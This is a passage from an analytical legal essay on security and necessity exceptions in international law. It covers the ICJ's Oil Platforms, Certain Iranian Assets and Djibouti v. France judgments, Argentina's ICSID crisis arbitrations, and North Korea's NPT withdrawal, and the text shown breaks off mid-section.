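The American case failed first on the evidence. The Court found the satellite pictures of the alleged Iranian missile site too unclear to prove the point. A Kuwaiti officer testified to seeing the missile pass overhead, but only ten years later, and the Arabic version of the statement did not give the direction of flight. The evidence about the mine was better, since other mines found nearby had serial numbers matching those of known Iranian mines. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive",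 because both sides in the war had been laying mines.

The Court added that the attacks would have failed the test even if Iran had been responsible for both incidents. The United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines and attacks on shipping, but there was no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that it had not thought destroying them necessary. Its forces had attacked one of the Reshadat platforms as a "target of opportunity" that was not in the original plan. The 1988 attacks were also part of a larger operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates, which the Court held was a disproportionate response to a mine that had damaged one ship without killing anyone.

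### Why Iran still lost

Iran's claim failed because the treaty protected only commerce "between the territories" of the two countries. The Court agreed that destroying oil platforms interferes with freedom of commerce in general. But Iraqi attacks had already put the Reshadat platforms out of action when the United States attacked them. Iran planned to restart production around 24 October 1987, and the United States banned imports of Iranian crude on 29 October. Iran had not proved that any of the platforms' oil would have reached the United States in those few days. The ban was already in force by the time of the second attack.

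Iran replied that its oil was still reaching the United States through refineries in western Europe. The Court accepted that considerable quantities of products made partly from Iranian crude were arriving, but it treated the trade as two separate sales, the first from Iran to a European buyer and the second from a European seller to an American buyer. Iran therefore lost largely because of an embargo that the United States had imposed. Iran had called the embargo unlawful but had not formally asked the Court to rule on it.

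This outcome makes *Oil Platforms* a weaker precedent on security exceptions than it first appears. The United States needed an exception only if it had breached the treaty, so the Court could have dismissed the claim for lack of a breach without discussing security. It took the exception first because the original dispute had been about the use of force and both governments considered that issue important. Ochoa Ruiz and Salamanca (2018) call the paragraphs on this choice controversial. The Court also relied on an American statement that the order of the questions was within the Court's discretion. Higgins, in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*, objected that the Court had taken this statement out of context, since the United States had also argued that the Court need not consider the exception if there was no breach.

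The vote is also misleading. The International Court of Justice's *Oil Platforms Decision of the Court* (2003) records a majority of fourteen to two for the finding that security did not justify the attacks. But the *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Al-Khasawneh* criticizes the Court for putting that finding in the same paragraph as the rejection of Iran's claim, which meant the judges had to accept or reject both together. In a separate opinion published by the Court, one judge who voted for the paragraph expressly disagreed with the part about security.

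### Frozen Iranian assets and the need for reasons

The International Court of Justice's *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023) applied the same 1955 treaty to an economic measure, so the law of self-defence did not displace the treaty's own test. A 2012 American executive order froze all assets of the Iranian government and Iranian financial institutions that were in the United States or controlled by Americans. The United States defended the order as a response to terrorism, arms trafficking and Iran's missile programme.

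The United States asked for "substantial deference" and cited the Court's 2008 judgment in Djibouti's case against France, which had recognised "a very considerable discretion" to refuse help with a criminal investigation. The Court answered that the verb "considers" in the treaty between Djibouti and France gave a state more discretion than the 1955 treaty did. It did not say precisely how much discretion the 1955 treaty allowed. "Even accepting" that the United States had "a certain margin of discretion", the Court would not simply accept its assertions, and the United States had the burden of showing that the order was necessary.

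The defence failed because the Court found "no mention of security considerations" in the order. The order's stated reasons for freezing the assets were the practices of Iranian banks, weak controls on money laundering and the resulting risks to the international financial system. Relying on the order's text is a sensible check on reasons invented after the event, but governments can easily adapt by mentioning security in future orders. When they do, the Court will have to examine whether the measure is actually necessary.

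Iwasawa (2023), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Iwasawa*, proposed that in such a case a court should ask whether the measure was rational, given the reasonable alternatives the government knew about at the time. Iwasawa thought it too strict to require proportionality or the option that least restricted the other party's rights. The test would let the government choose between workable options but require it to show some basis for its choice.

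Iran won only part of the case. According to Reuters' *World Court rules US illegally froze some Iranian assets* (2023), the Court ordered compensation for some Iranian companies but held that it had no jurisdiction over $1.75 billion belonging to Iran's central bank. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2018, but Bangkok Post's *ICJ rules US illegally froze Iran’s assets* (2023) notes that the treaty was still in force when the United States froze the companies' assets.

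In July 2018 Iran brought a separate case under the same treaty over the sanctions that the United States reimposed after leaving the 2015 nuclear agreement. In February 2021 the Court held that it had jurisdiction and left the security exception for the merits. It had not ruled on the merits by early 2025.

### What the missing words imply

These judgments leave little doubt that a court with jurisdiction may decide whether a measure was necessary if the clause refers simply to "necessary" measures. Iwasawa records that by 2023 even the United States accepted that the clause in the 1955 treaty was not self-judging.

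The effect of including "it considers" in a clause is much less clear. In 1986 the Court used the contrast with the GATT to support its jurisdiction, which suggests that the GATT wording might have removed it. Critics reply that the Court made this remark in passing, because nobody had asked it to interpret the GATT and it had already found jurisdiction on another ground. That other ground counts against the suggestion. A security exception is part of its treaty with or without the words "it considers", so a dispute about it would still concern the treaty's interpretation or application.

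Defenders of the contrast argue that the difference in wording must have some effect. The United States had accepted the GATT's wording in 1947 and agreed to a clause without it nine years later. If courts examined necessity equally strictly under both, the GATT's extra words would be pointless. The argument is good, but it shows only that the words change something. The Court again relied heavily on the contrast in 1986 when it explained why necessity was not "purely a question for the subjective judgment of the party". The contrast supports lighter review of necessity under the GATT, but it has no bearing on whether a court may hear the case.

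The comparison is also less exact because the security exception in the 1956 treaty has no list of circumstances like the GATT's. If each party could judge necessity for itself, a court would have almost nothing left to check. The drafters may have put the main limit in a different place in each treaty. If so, the 1956 wording does not show that a GATT member may also decide for itself whether a listed circumstance exists.

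The Court has not sharply distinguished security exceptions that contain the words "it considers" from those that do not. Iwasawa points out that in *Oil Platforms* the Court described the 1955 clause as covering measures that a party "considers to be 'necessary'", although those words are not in the clause. In 2008 it cited *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms* as cases about provisions that give states wide discretion. Iwasawa concludes that "it considers" makes a state's discretion explicit, but that a security exception without those words still gives the state "a fair measure" of it. The 2023 judgment is consistent with this, since the Court compared the two kinds of clause by how much discretion they allow.

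The words "it considers" would probably not have justified most of the American measures. The law of self-defence would have governed the attacks on the platforms under either wording. A reviewer looking only for good faith might still have asked why an order supposedly about security did not mention security. The embargo against Nicaragua is different, because the President formally declared a threat on the day he imposed it. If the Court had asked only whether he honestly thought the embargo necessary, the United States would probably have won on that point.

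## Argentina's financial crisis and the customary defence of necessity

A state that breaks a treaty in an emergency can plead necessity under general international law, even if the treaty contains no exception. This defence excuses the breach if the state satisfies a tribunal that it met strict conditions. Argentina pleaded necessity after its economy collapsed in 2001–02. It also relied on an exception in its investment treaty with the United States, worded much like the clauses in *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms*. Between 2005 and 2008, five tribunals hearing American companies' claims refused to let Argentina decide for itself whether the exception applied. Three rejected its defence, and two accepted at least part of it.

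### What a state must prove

The standard statement of customary necessity is Article 25 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state may not plead necessity unless its act:

- is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and
- does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.

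Even a state that meets both conditions cannot plead necessity if the obligation excludes the plea, as some wartime humanitarian treaties do, or if the state contributed to the emergency. The Commission chose this restrictive, negative wording because governments had abused the plea. Its commentary suggests that the classic abuse was Germany's attempt to justify occupying Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914.

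The International Court of Justice had applied almost the same conditions, from an earlier draft, in the *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* case in 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams and power plants on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on its share and pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". It feared that the upstream reservoir would spoil the groundwater and kill off wildlife, and that the dam at Nagymaros would damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

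The Court accepted that protecting the environment was an essential interest, so a state can plead necessity even when its existence is not threatened. But Hungary failed to show a grave and imminent peril. A committee of its own Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that nobody could yet evaluate the environmental effects, and that a reliable forecast would take at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were finished. The Court held that such uncertainty, however serious, could not establish a peril. A distant danger can count as imminent, but only if it is already clear that it will happen. This test is hard to meet for a government facing a possible disaster it cannot yet measure. The Commission's later commentary is slightly less strict, allowing some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

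Hungary could also have protected itself by regularly dumping gravel into the river below the dam to counter erosion, or by purifying river water for Budapest. The Court did not think it mattered that these measures would have cost more.

Finally, the Court held that Hungary had helped to bring about any state of necessity that existed. Hungary had signed the treaty after many technical studies, asked to slow the work down in 1983 and to speed it up in early 1989, and then stopped it three months later. This is the least convincing part of the judgment, since Hungary's changes of mind did not make the dam more dangerous. But the Court did not need this finding, as the plea had already failed.

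Citing the Commission, the Court added that the state pleading necessity is "not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions. At Nuremberg, German defence counsel had argued that states were the sole judges of their own claims of self-defence. The Court could review Hungary's plea without deciding whose scientists were right, because the plea failed even on Hungary's own evidence. The arbitrators in Argentina's cases would have to decide between economists on much less settled questions.

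In 1912 a tribunal considered whether necessity could excuse a state from paying a debt. It accepted that a state might delay payment if paying would endanger its existence, but doubted that paying the six million francs the Ottoman Empire owed to Russian claimants would do so.

### Argentina breaks its promises to gas investors

When Argentina privatised its gas industry in the early 1990s, it told investors that the companies could calculate their tariffs in dollars and raise them in line with American producer prices. A 1991 law had fixed the peso at one dollar. CMS Gas Transmission, an American company, bought just under 30 per cent of TGN, which ran one of the country's main pipeline networks.

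The arrangement failed in the recession that followed. Argentina suspended the price adjustments in 2000, and in January 2002 an Emergency Law ended the fixed exchange rate and the right to dollar tariffs. The companies still collected the same number of pesos, but within months a dollar cost more than three. The economy shrank by 4.4 per cent in 2001 and 10.9 per cent in 2002.

The 1991 investment treaty between the United States and Argentina let American companies bring claims without going through their government. The companies took their claims to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that sets up a separate tribunal for each claim. Kurtz (2007), in *ICSID Annulment Committee Rules on the Relationship between Customary and Treaty Exceptions*, counted 26 claims still pending against Argentina at ICSID, most of them about the crisis.

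Argentina's main defence was Article XI, under which the treaty "shall not preclude the application by either Party of measures necessary for the ...", for the fulfilment of a party's obligations concerning international peace or security, or for "the protection of its own essential security interests".

### The argument that Article XI was self-judging

Argentina maintained that it could decide for itself when its security required extraordinary measures and how far they should go. Because Article XI lacks the words "it considers", Argentina relied on American treaty practice. Its expert in the CMS case, the international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter, argued that after losing to Nicaragua in 1986 the United States had wanted its security exceptions to be self-judging, and that reciprocity entitled Argentina to the same reading. She did not go as far as Argentina, and accepted that a tribunal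 could still check whether it had acted in good faith.

The CMS tribunal answered, in the award published by ICSID, that states which want to decide such matters unilaterally say so "expressly" in the treaty. It cited the GATT and a treaty between the United States and Russia whose protocol confirms that the security exception is self-judging. The Russian treaty is ambiguous evidence, since a government might "confirm" something it thought was true of all its treaties. But even if American officials thought so in 1991, one party's private understanding does not bind the other party or a tribunal. The United States later added "it considers" to its model treaty, which would hardly have been necessary if the older wording had been clear.

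The tribunal conceded that a government in an emergency will act without asking a court first. But if someone then challenged the measures, the tribunal would examine their substance as well as the government's good faith.

### One test for two defences

The CMS tribunal accepted that a major economic crisis could threaten a state's essential security interests. It then used the conditions of the customary defence of necessity to decide whether Argentina could rely on Article XI.

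The tribunal found that the crisis was severe but had not led to "total economic and social collapse". It noted that economists had suggested several alternatives to Argentina's measures, including adopting the dollar as the currency and subsidising the people worst affected. It declined to say whether any of these would have been better, since the existence of other options was enough to show that Argentina's measures were not the only way to respond. It also found that government policies going back to the 1980s had contributed substantially to the crisis. It concluded that some elements of necessity were "partially present here and there", but that Argentina had to satisfy all of them.

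Applied this way, the "only way" condition is almost impossible for a government to meet in an economic crisis, because economists can nearly always suggest another policy. By contrast, a state may have few options when a ship is about to spill its oil.

The tribunal also largely ignored public order, a separate purpose in Article XI. As Kurtz points out, customary necessity has no such category, so a tribunal that interprets the treaty through custom is likely to miss it. The omission was serious because riots had brought down Argentina's president in December 2001.

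The other tribunals related the treaty to custom in different ways:

| Case | Self-judging? | How the tribunal related Article XI to customary necessity | Did the defence succeed? | Compensation awarded | Result on annulment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS (2005) | No | Applied the customary conditions to both | No | $133.2 million | 2007: committee criticised the necessity ruling but left it and the compensation in place |
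| LG&E (2006–07) | No | Applied Article XI first, then used custom to support the result | Yes, from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003 | $57.4 million, for losses outside that period | No committee ruled |
| Enron (2007) | No | Treated the two as inseparable | No | $106.2 million | 2010: committee annulled the necessity findings and the damages |
| Sempra (2007) | No | Took the conditions for Article XI from custom | No | $128.3 million | 2010: committee annulled the whole award |
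| Continental Casualty (2008) | No, but Argentina had a margin of discretion | Applied Article XI separately, with a test from trade law | Yes, for almost the whole claim | $2.8 million | 2011: committee rejected both sides' applications |

The first four cases concerned gas companies, but Continental Casualty owned an Argentine insurer and complained mainly that the emergency measures had harmed its deposits and holdings of government debt. Its tribunal took the meaning of "necessary" from WTO rulings on the GATT's general exceptions, which cover matters such as public health and are separate from the security exception. It asked whether Argentina's measures had materially helped to meet the crisis and whether a less harmful alternative had been reasonably available. The tribunal awarded compensation only for treasury bills that Argentina restructured in December 2004, when the worst of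 the crisis was over.

Kurtz had suggested in 2007 that tribunals might learn from a WTO ruling on public order. Borrowing a test from trade law is problematic because the investment treaty did not refer to the GATT, and the treaty's exception covers graver interests than most on the GATT's general list. But the test at least let the tribunal interpret "necessary" in a way that a real policy could satisfy.

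### Why an exception differs from an excuse

The main legal error in the CMS award was to treat the treaty exception in Article XI and the customary defence of necessity as the same test. An exception limits what the state promised. If Argentina's tariff measures fell within Article XI, the treaty did not forbid them, so Argentina had not breached it. Customary necessity applies only after a breach, and excuses the state from responsibility for it.

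A tribunal should therefore start with the treaty's exception. If it applies, the treaty claim fails for the period of the emergency. If it does not apply and the state has breached the treaty, the tribunal can consider whether customary necessity excuses the breach.

The order affects who bears the loss. Suppose an emergency tariff freeze costs a foreign company $100 million. If the treaty's exception covers the freeze, the company is owed nothing under the treaty. If the freeze is a breach that necessity excuses, the company may still have a claim, because Article 27 of the Commission's articles leaves open "the question of compensation for any material loss". Under the same article, the state must comply with the obligation again when the emergency ends. In the Danube case, Hungary accepted that it would have had to compensate its partner even if its plea of necessity had succeeded.

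The CMS tribunal went further and held that Argentina would have owed compensation even if its defence had succeeded. Otherwise, it reasoned, investors would bear the whole cost of protecting Argentina's interests. But the two governments had agreed to the exception, even if the tribunal's reasoning is a fair objection to broad exceptions. Article 27 does not require compensation either, since the Commission's commentary expressly leaves the states concerned to agree whether any is due and how much.

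Merging the tests also leaves Article XI with almost no effect, because a state that satisfies every condition of customary necessity already has an excuse without the treaty. Two governments are unlikely to negotiate an exception available only to a party that does not need it. IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* (2018), a research institute's summary of the case, accordingly concludes from the litigation that a state need not satisfy Article 25 to use a defence in a treaty.

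The conditions of customary necessity limit an excuse, and it is hard to see why they should also limit a permission the parties agreed separately. A respectable argument for applying them is that the treaty does not define "necessary", so a tribunal might look to general law for its meaning. Kurtz notes that the ICJ did something similar with the law of self-defence in *Oil Platforms*. But the law on the use of force prohibits attacks whether or not a commercial treaty exists, whereas customary necessity does not prohibit anything.

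### The annulment committees

ICSID awards cannot be appealed, but a losing party can ask a new three-member committee to annul an award on a few narrow grounds, such as that the tribunal manifestly exceeded its powers or failed to give reasons. These grounds do not include misreading the law.

The committee in the CMS case included two former ICJ judges and James Crawford, who had led the International Law Commission's work on the final version of Article 25. In September 2007 it found that the tribunal had made a "manifest error of law" by merging the two defences. According to IISD, it found a second such error in the tribunal's treatment of compensation, which the committee thought Argentina could not owe for any period in which Article XI applied. The committee held that it could not annul the ruling, because the tribunal had applied Article XI, though "cryptically and defectively".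 It did annul a separate finding that Argentina had broken a promise to honour its commitments to investors, but Argentina still owed $133.2 million because the tribunal had also found that it treated CMS unfairly.

The Sempra award contained much the same error. ICSID's *Sempra Energy International v. Argentina* records Argentina's argument that the tribunal had replaced Article XI with the state of necessity, and Sempra's reply that even a manifest error of law is not a ground for annulment. In 2010 the committee agreed that an ordinary error of law was not enough, but held that the tribunal had failed to apply Article XI at all. It therefore found that the tribunal had exceeded its powers and annulled the whole award.

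A month later, the Enron committee objected instead that the tribunal had relied on an economist's opinion that Argentina had other options, without first deciding what "only way" meant in law. The tribunal had not asked, for instance, whether an alternative counts if it would probably have worked less well or would also have broken the treaty. This criticism applies to most uses of the "only way" condition. An economist can list the policies available to a government, but the tribunal has to decide which of them defeat the defence.

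Mondaq's *The recent annulments of two ICSID arbitral awards in Sempra* attributes the contrast with CMS to the committees' different views of annulment. The CMS committee thought that a tribunal that applies the right clause badly has still applied it, while the Sempra committee thought that a tribunal that decides by the wrong rule has not applied the right one. More than $100 million depended on this distinction, which is a fine one, though both positions are defensible.

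### Why the tribunals disagreed

The tribunals disagreed partly because they applied different rules, but that cannot explain the difference between CMS and LG&E, because the LG&E tribunal also considered Article 25 and thought Argentina satisfied it.

The "only way" condition shows how this happened. The CMS tribunal asked whether Argentina could have chosen different policies, and it clearly could have. The LG&E tribunal asked whether Argentina had needed a general economic recovery programme. It accepted that one could be designed in several ways, but concluded that adopting some such programme was the only possible response and that the programme had to deal with utility tariffs. The tribunals described the government's act at different levels of detail, though neither misunderstood the facts, and Article 25 does not specify which level is right.

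The tribunals also differed on who had to prove whether Argentina had contributed to the crisis. In LG&E, the tribunal held that the companies had not shown that Argentina had done so. In CMS, the tribunal drew its own conclusion from two decades of economic policy. The Continental Casualty tribunal was reluctant to fault Argentina for policies that the International Monetary Fund had supported in the 1990s.

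The choice of arbitrators only partly explains the different outcomes. Francisco Orrego Vicuña presided over the CMS, Enron and Sempra tribunals, so their rejections of the defence are not really three independent opinions. But Francisco Rezek sat in both CMS and LG&E, and Albert Jan van den Berg in both LG&E and Enron, and each joined opposite decisions on the same crisis. Differences in the evidence and argument in each case may account for some of this, though the inconsistency still suggests that the legal conditions did little to determine the result.

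Under objective review, the parties therefore knew who would decide but had little idea what the decision would be. This was partly because ICSID has no appeal court to settle the meaning of a phrase like "only way". A standing court might have produced a consistent answer after one or two cases, but a government drafting emergency laws in January 2002 could not have known whether the court would choose the CMS or the LG&E reading.

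Good-faith review would probably have been more predictable, and better for Argentina. The LG&E tribunal said that good-faith review would not have differed much from the review it carried out. That may have been true in LG&E, where Argentina largely won on necessity anyway. In CMS, good-faith review would probably have changed the result, because the tribunal called the government's perception of the crisis "understandable" and rejected the company's claim that pleading necessity was an abuse of rights. A tribunal limited to reviewing good faith could hardly have rejected the defence after those findings. The outcome would also have been more predictable for the companies, mainly because they could expect to lose.

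## Djibouti v. France: good-faith review and the duty to give reasons

None of the tribunals in Argentina's cases had to carry out good-faith review. According to Schill and Briese, no international court or tribunal had applied a self-judging treaty clause before the International Court of Justice decided *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)* in 2008. France had refused to send Djibouti the file of a French murder investigation, under a clause that let it refuse if it considered its essential interests at risk. The Court reviewed the refusal lightly and upheld it, but found that France had broken the treaty by not giving its reasons.

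### The request for the Borrel file

Bernard Borrel, a French judge, was advising Djibouti's justice ministry when he died in October 1995. His charred body was found 80 kilometres from the capital. Djibouti's investigators concluded that he had killed himself. New forensic reports cast doubt on this, and France opened a murder investigation in 1997. A former officer of Djibouti's presidential guard later implicated several Djiboutians, including Ismaël Omar Guelleh, who was president by the time the case reached the ICJ.

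Djibouti carried out three French requests for evidence and let investigators into presidential premises. In November 2004 a Djiboutian judge opened a new inquiry and sent France a letter rogatory (a formal request from one country's courts to another's) asking for a copy of the French file. The 35-volume file included material from 25 declassified intelligence notes. French ministers seemed willing to help. The defence minister did not oppose sending a partial copy without the intelligence material, and in January 2005 an aide to the justice minister told Djibouti's ambassador that a copy should be ready by the end of February.

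The decision belonged to Sophie Clément, the judge in charge of the French investigation, who refused on 8 February. In a written order to the Paris prosecutor, she explained that sending the file would indirectly give French intelligence documents to a foreign political authority. She also suspected that Djibouti had opened its inquiry only to find out what the file contained. The Djiboutian prosecutor who had asked for the inquiry was himself under investigation in France, accused of pressing the former guard officer to change his story. A French court convicted him in his absence in March 2008, while the ICJ was considering its judgment.

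Nobody sent Clément's order to Djibouti. In June 2005 the French ambassador wrote only that France was "not in a position to comply". France later maintained that it had also sent a letter on 31 May citing the relevant treaty article, but it could not prove this. Djibouti learned Clément's reasons in July 2007 from a pleading France filed in the case.

### What good faith required of France

In their 1986 convention, Djibouti and France promised each other "the widest measure" of mutual help in criminal cases. Article 2(c) let a state refuse a request if it "considers" that carrying it out would probably harm its sovereignty, its security, its *ordre public* (public policy) or another essential interest. Article 17 required a state to give reasons for any refusal.

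The case did not really test whether the word "considers" can exclude the Court's jurisdiction, because France consented to jurisdiction after the dispute arose. France had no standing acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, and no treaty between the two countries provided for it. In a letter of July 2006, France consented for this case only and accepted that the Court could rule on the refusal. Schill and Briese cite the case to support their view that self-judging clauses do not normally remove jurisdiction. It is better evidence that disputes over such clauses are justiciable, since the Court found that legal criteria could be applied to France's discretion.

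Neither state was a party to the Vienna Convention, but the Court held that the duty of good faith codified there still limited France's discretion. In the Court's view, good faith required France's reasons for refusing assistance to be among those that Article 2 of the states' mutual assistance convention allowed. That convention also required the refusal to come from someone with authority under French law.

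Djibouti objected that a single investigating judge could not determine France's essential interests. The Court answered that who could decide was a question of French law, and that the Paris Court of Appeal had settled it in 2006 by holding that the decision was for the investigating judge, Clément, to make.

The Court quoted the part of Clément's order about intelligence documents and the safety of French agents, and found that these reasons fell within Article 2(c). It upheld the refusal even though it admitted that the order did not explain why France could not send part of the file. The Court had learned only from France's pleadings that the sensitive information ran through all 35 volumes.

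Djibouti also argued that France was no longer free to refuse in this case. Djibouti had carried out France's requests and expected the same in return, and it read the aide's letter of January 2005 as a promise. The Court held that each request had to be judged separately, because otherwise the exceptions would have no effect once a state had received help. It added that the aide could not promise something that only the investigating judge could decide.

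The Court's test amounts to comparing the stated reason with the list in the clause. This avoids the problem Lauterpacht raised in *Interhandel*, that a court would have to distinguish finely between an unreasonable decision and a dishonest one. But the test is also easy to pass. Schill and Briese point out that a state could win by offering a legitimate reason that was not its main one. The WTO panel's 2019 plausibility test goes slightly further, because it compares the measure itself with the interest it is supposed to protect.

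### Why France had to explain its refusal

France argued that Djibouti knew France was relying on Article 2(c), because one of Djibouti's own pleadings referred to a letter from Clément to that effect. It also argued that Djibouti had received the reasons during the lawsuit. The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments. Djibouti's lawyers explained that they had never had the letter and had inferred it from French media reports, and the Court held that information from the press did not count. It also held that a state does not perform a duty to give reasons by letting the other side discover them in litigation. Even if the letter of 31 May had arrived, a bare reference to Article 2(c) would not have been enough, because France owed Djibouti at least a brief explanation.

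The Court gave two practical purposes for the duty to give reasons. An explanation lets the refusing state show that it acted in good faith, and it may help the requesting state see how to change its request so that it can succeed. One of the judges added a third purpose, which is to discipline the decision-maker, who has to find a ground that can be written down. The Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes a similar duty on a state that withdraws from it.

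Djibouti argued that a refusal without reasons was invalid, so France could not rely on Article 2(c). The Court held that the duty to give reasons was separate from Article 2(c). The convention did not make the right to refuse depend on giving reasons, though the parties could have included that condition. This is a sensible reading of the text. On Djibouti's reading, a government might have to hand over real secrets because an official had failed to give reasons.

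The judges unanimously found that France had breached Article 17. By fifteen votes to one, they rejected Djibouti's other claims, including complaints about French summonses to its president and two officials. In *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Yusuf*, the one dissenter thought that France had also breached its duty to help.

The only remedy was the finding of a breach, which the Court called "appropriate satisfaction". It did not order France to publish its reasons, because they were already public. It also did not order France to send an edited copy of the file, because the refusal itself was lawful. It added that it could not have decided which pages to remove anyway, because it had never seen the file.

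### Judge Keith on misuse of power

In his declaration, Judge Keith (2008) agreed with the result but thought the Court had accepted France's reasons too easily. He relied on the principles of abuse of rights and misuse of power, which require a state to use a discretion for its proper purpose and disregard irrelevant matters. France's lawyers had accepted that these principles might be relevant.

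Clément seemed to have taken irrelevant matters into account. Keith thought Article 2(c) had nothing to do with her suspicion about Djibouti's motives or her complaint that a Djiboutian official had ignored a French witness summons. He accepted that she might have mentioned both only as background.

A defender of the refusal could reply that keeping evidence away from a suspect is a matter of *ordre public*. The Court's summary of Clément's grounds mentioned the other French case, but as Keith observed, the passage the Court quoted to support those grounds seemed to concern only the intelligence documents.

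Keith's second criticism was that Clément knew the declassified documents but assessed the harm their release would do only in the most general terms. She also did not explain why 25 notes, about 50 pages in all, justified withholding 35 volumes. France's lawyer told the Court that the sensitive information had spread through the entire file, but admitted that he had not seen the notes. Keith thought Clément should have considered sending part of the file or suggesting that Djibouti narrow its request.

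Keith maintained that none of this questioned France's judgment of its own interests. That is mostly fair, because he asked whether Clément had considered a partial copy, not whether France could safely have sent one. His complaint that she described the harm too generally comes closer to the substance of the decision. A government protecting secrets often cannot describe the harm in detail without revealing some of them.

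He concluded that France had not yet made a lawful decision on the request. Even so, he would not have ordered France to do anything, because time had passed and Djibouti had never asked it to explain or reconsider its refusal. This seems harsh on Djibouti, since Article 17 required France to give reasons without being asked.

### Reviewing a state as courts review a government agency

Schill and Briese propose turning Keith's approach into a general method. Keith had been a judge and law reformer in New Zealand, and they think his questions probably came from administrative law, which domestic courts use to review decisions by public bodies. For example, a planning authority may have discretion to grant or refuse a building permit, but a court can set its decision aside if the authority misused that discretion.

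National courts use different tests to review administrative decisions. English courts have traditionally asked whether a decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. American courts ask whether it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". French courts look for manifest errors and misuse of power, and German courts also check whether the agency treated similar cases alike. Despite these differences, the courts mainly examine how an agency reached its decision and do not replace its judgment with their own.

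An international tribunal using this method would first separate the part of the clause that the state judges for itself from the rest, which it would review in the ordinary way. For the self-judging part it would ask:

- whether the state acted for a purpose that the clause and the treaty allow;
- whether it considered the relevant matters and disregarded irrelevant ones;
- whether it investigated the facts properly and avoided an arbitrary result;
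- whether it followed the required procedure and gave its reasons.

Schill and Briese reject two other versions of good-faith review. Under the first, the complaining state would have to prove bad faith, since international law presumes that states act in good faith. But it could rarely obtain the security information needed to prove this. Under the second, a court would assess whether the measure was proportionate, which risks treating a self-judging clause much like an ordinary one.

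To illustrate the method, suppose two states have a convention like the one between France and Djibouti. One asks the other for the bank records of a shipping company it suspects of bribery. The records fill 4,000 pages, of which 12 show payments for naval equipment. The requested state's justice minister, who has the authority to decide, refuses to send any of the records and writes one sentence citing national security.

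The refusal would probably pass the good-faith test the Court applied in 2008, because national security is a listed ground for refusal and the competent official made the decision. Its single sentence of explanation might still breach the duty to give reasons.

Under Schill and Briese's method, the tribunal would go further and find the purpose improper if a memo showed that the minister wanted to punish the other state over fishing rights. If nobody had asked whether the other 3,988 pages could be sent, the minister would have ignored a relevant matter. If the ministry had given similar naval records to a third state a month earlier, the refusal would look arbitrary unless the ministry could explain the difference. But the tribunal would not decide whether disclosing the 12 pages would endanger the navy. If the minister then sent everything else and withheld those pages with a short explanation,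 the tribunal would have to accept the decision.

The comparison with domestic law has limits. A domestic court can usually obtain the agency's papers, annul its decision and require a new one, whereas an international court often depends on what the state chooses to disclose. It is also hard to review only the process. Schill and Briese themselves would let a WTO panel ask whether a clearly less restrictive measure would obviously have worked just as well, which concerns the measure itself rather than how the government chose it.

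### What the reasons were worth

The Court could test France's good faith only because Clément had written down her reasons in 2005, before Djibouti sued. Written reasons commit a government to an account that others can check, even though governments that expect review can choose their words carefully and some will simply recite the treaty. Most of Keith's criticisms came from comparing Clément's order with the defence minister's letter and with what France's lawyer later told the Court.

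The lawsuit got Djibouti an explanation more than two years after the refusal, but not the file. The delay defeated one of the purposes the Court gave for requiring reasons. If France had explained itself in February 2005, Djibouti could have asked for the file without the intelligence material, a disclosure the defence minister had already said he would not oppose. Clément might well have refused that request too, because she distrusted Djibouti's motives. But she could not have relied so easily on the intelligence documents the second time, and France might have had to defend its suspicions openly.

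## North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty: notice and reasons without a court

North Korea has twice given reasons for leaving the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Unlike France's reasons for refusing Djibouti, which eventually came before a court, North Korea's could not be referred to one under the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, suspended it a day before it would have taken effect, and revived it in January 2003, claiming that only one day of notice remained. Governments still disagree about whether it has left the treaty.

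The NPT recognises five nuclear-armed states, which promise to negotiate disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

### What Article X leaves to the departing state

Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), allows a party to withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its country's supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to all other parties and to the UN Security Council, and include a statement of the events it "regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests".

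Most of this wording came from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) compare the two clauses and identify what the NPT's drafters added: the notice to the Security Council and the statement of events. The drafters therefore added procedural requirements but left the decision to the state, as in the 1963 treaty.

In Article X, the word "decides" governs the whole description of the grounds for withdrawal, so its wording leaves more to the state than that of GATT Article XXI(b), which lists the circumstances that qualify. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, therefore thought it did not matter whether North Korea's accusations against the United States were objectively true. Kirgis added that customary law arguably requires the state to decide in good faith, but that the treaty has no mechanism for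 checking whether it did.

Outsiders can still count the days of notice, see who received the notice and read the statement. They can also check whether the stated events relate to the subject of the treaty. A fishing dispute, for example, would not. But if a government says that a danger connected with nuclear weapons threatened its country's supreme interests, outsiders cannot easily show that the danger was too small to do so.

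### 1993: a notice suspended a day early

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but accepted safeguards only in 1992. Inspectors' measurements did not match the plutonium production it had declared, and in February 1993 the IAEA's board demanded access to two undeclared sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal. Its stated reasons were the board's demand, which it considered biased, and Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise that it called a rehearsal for nuclear war.

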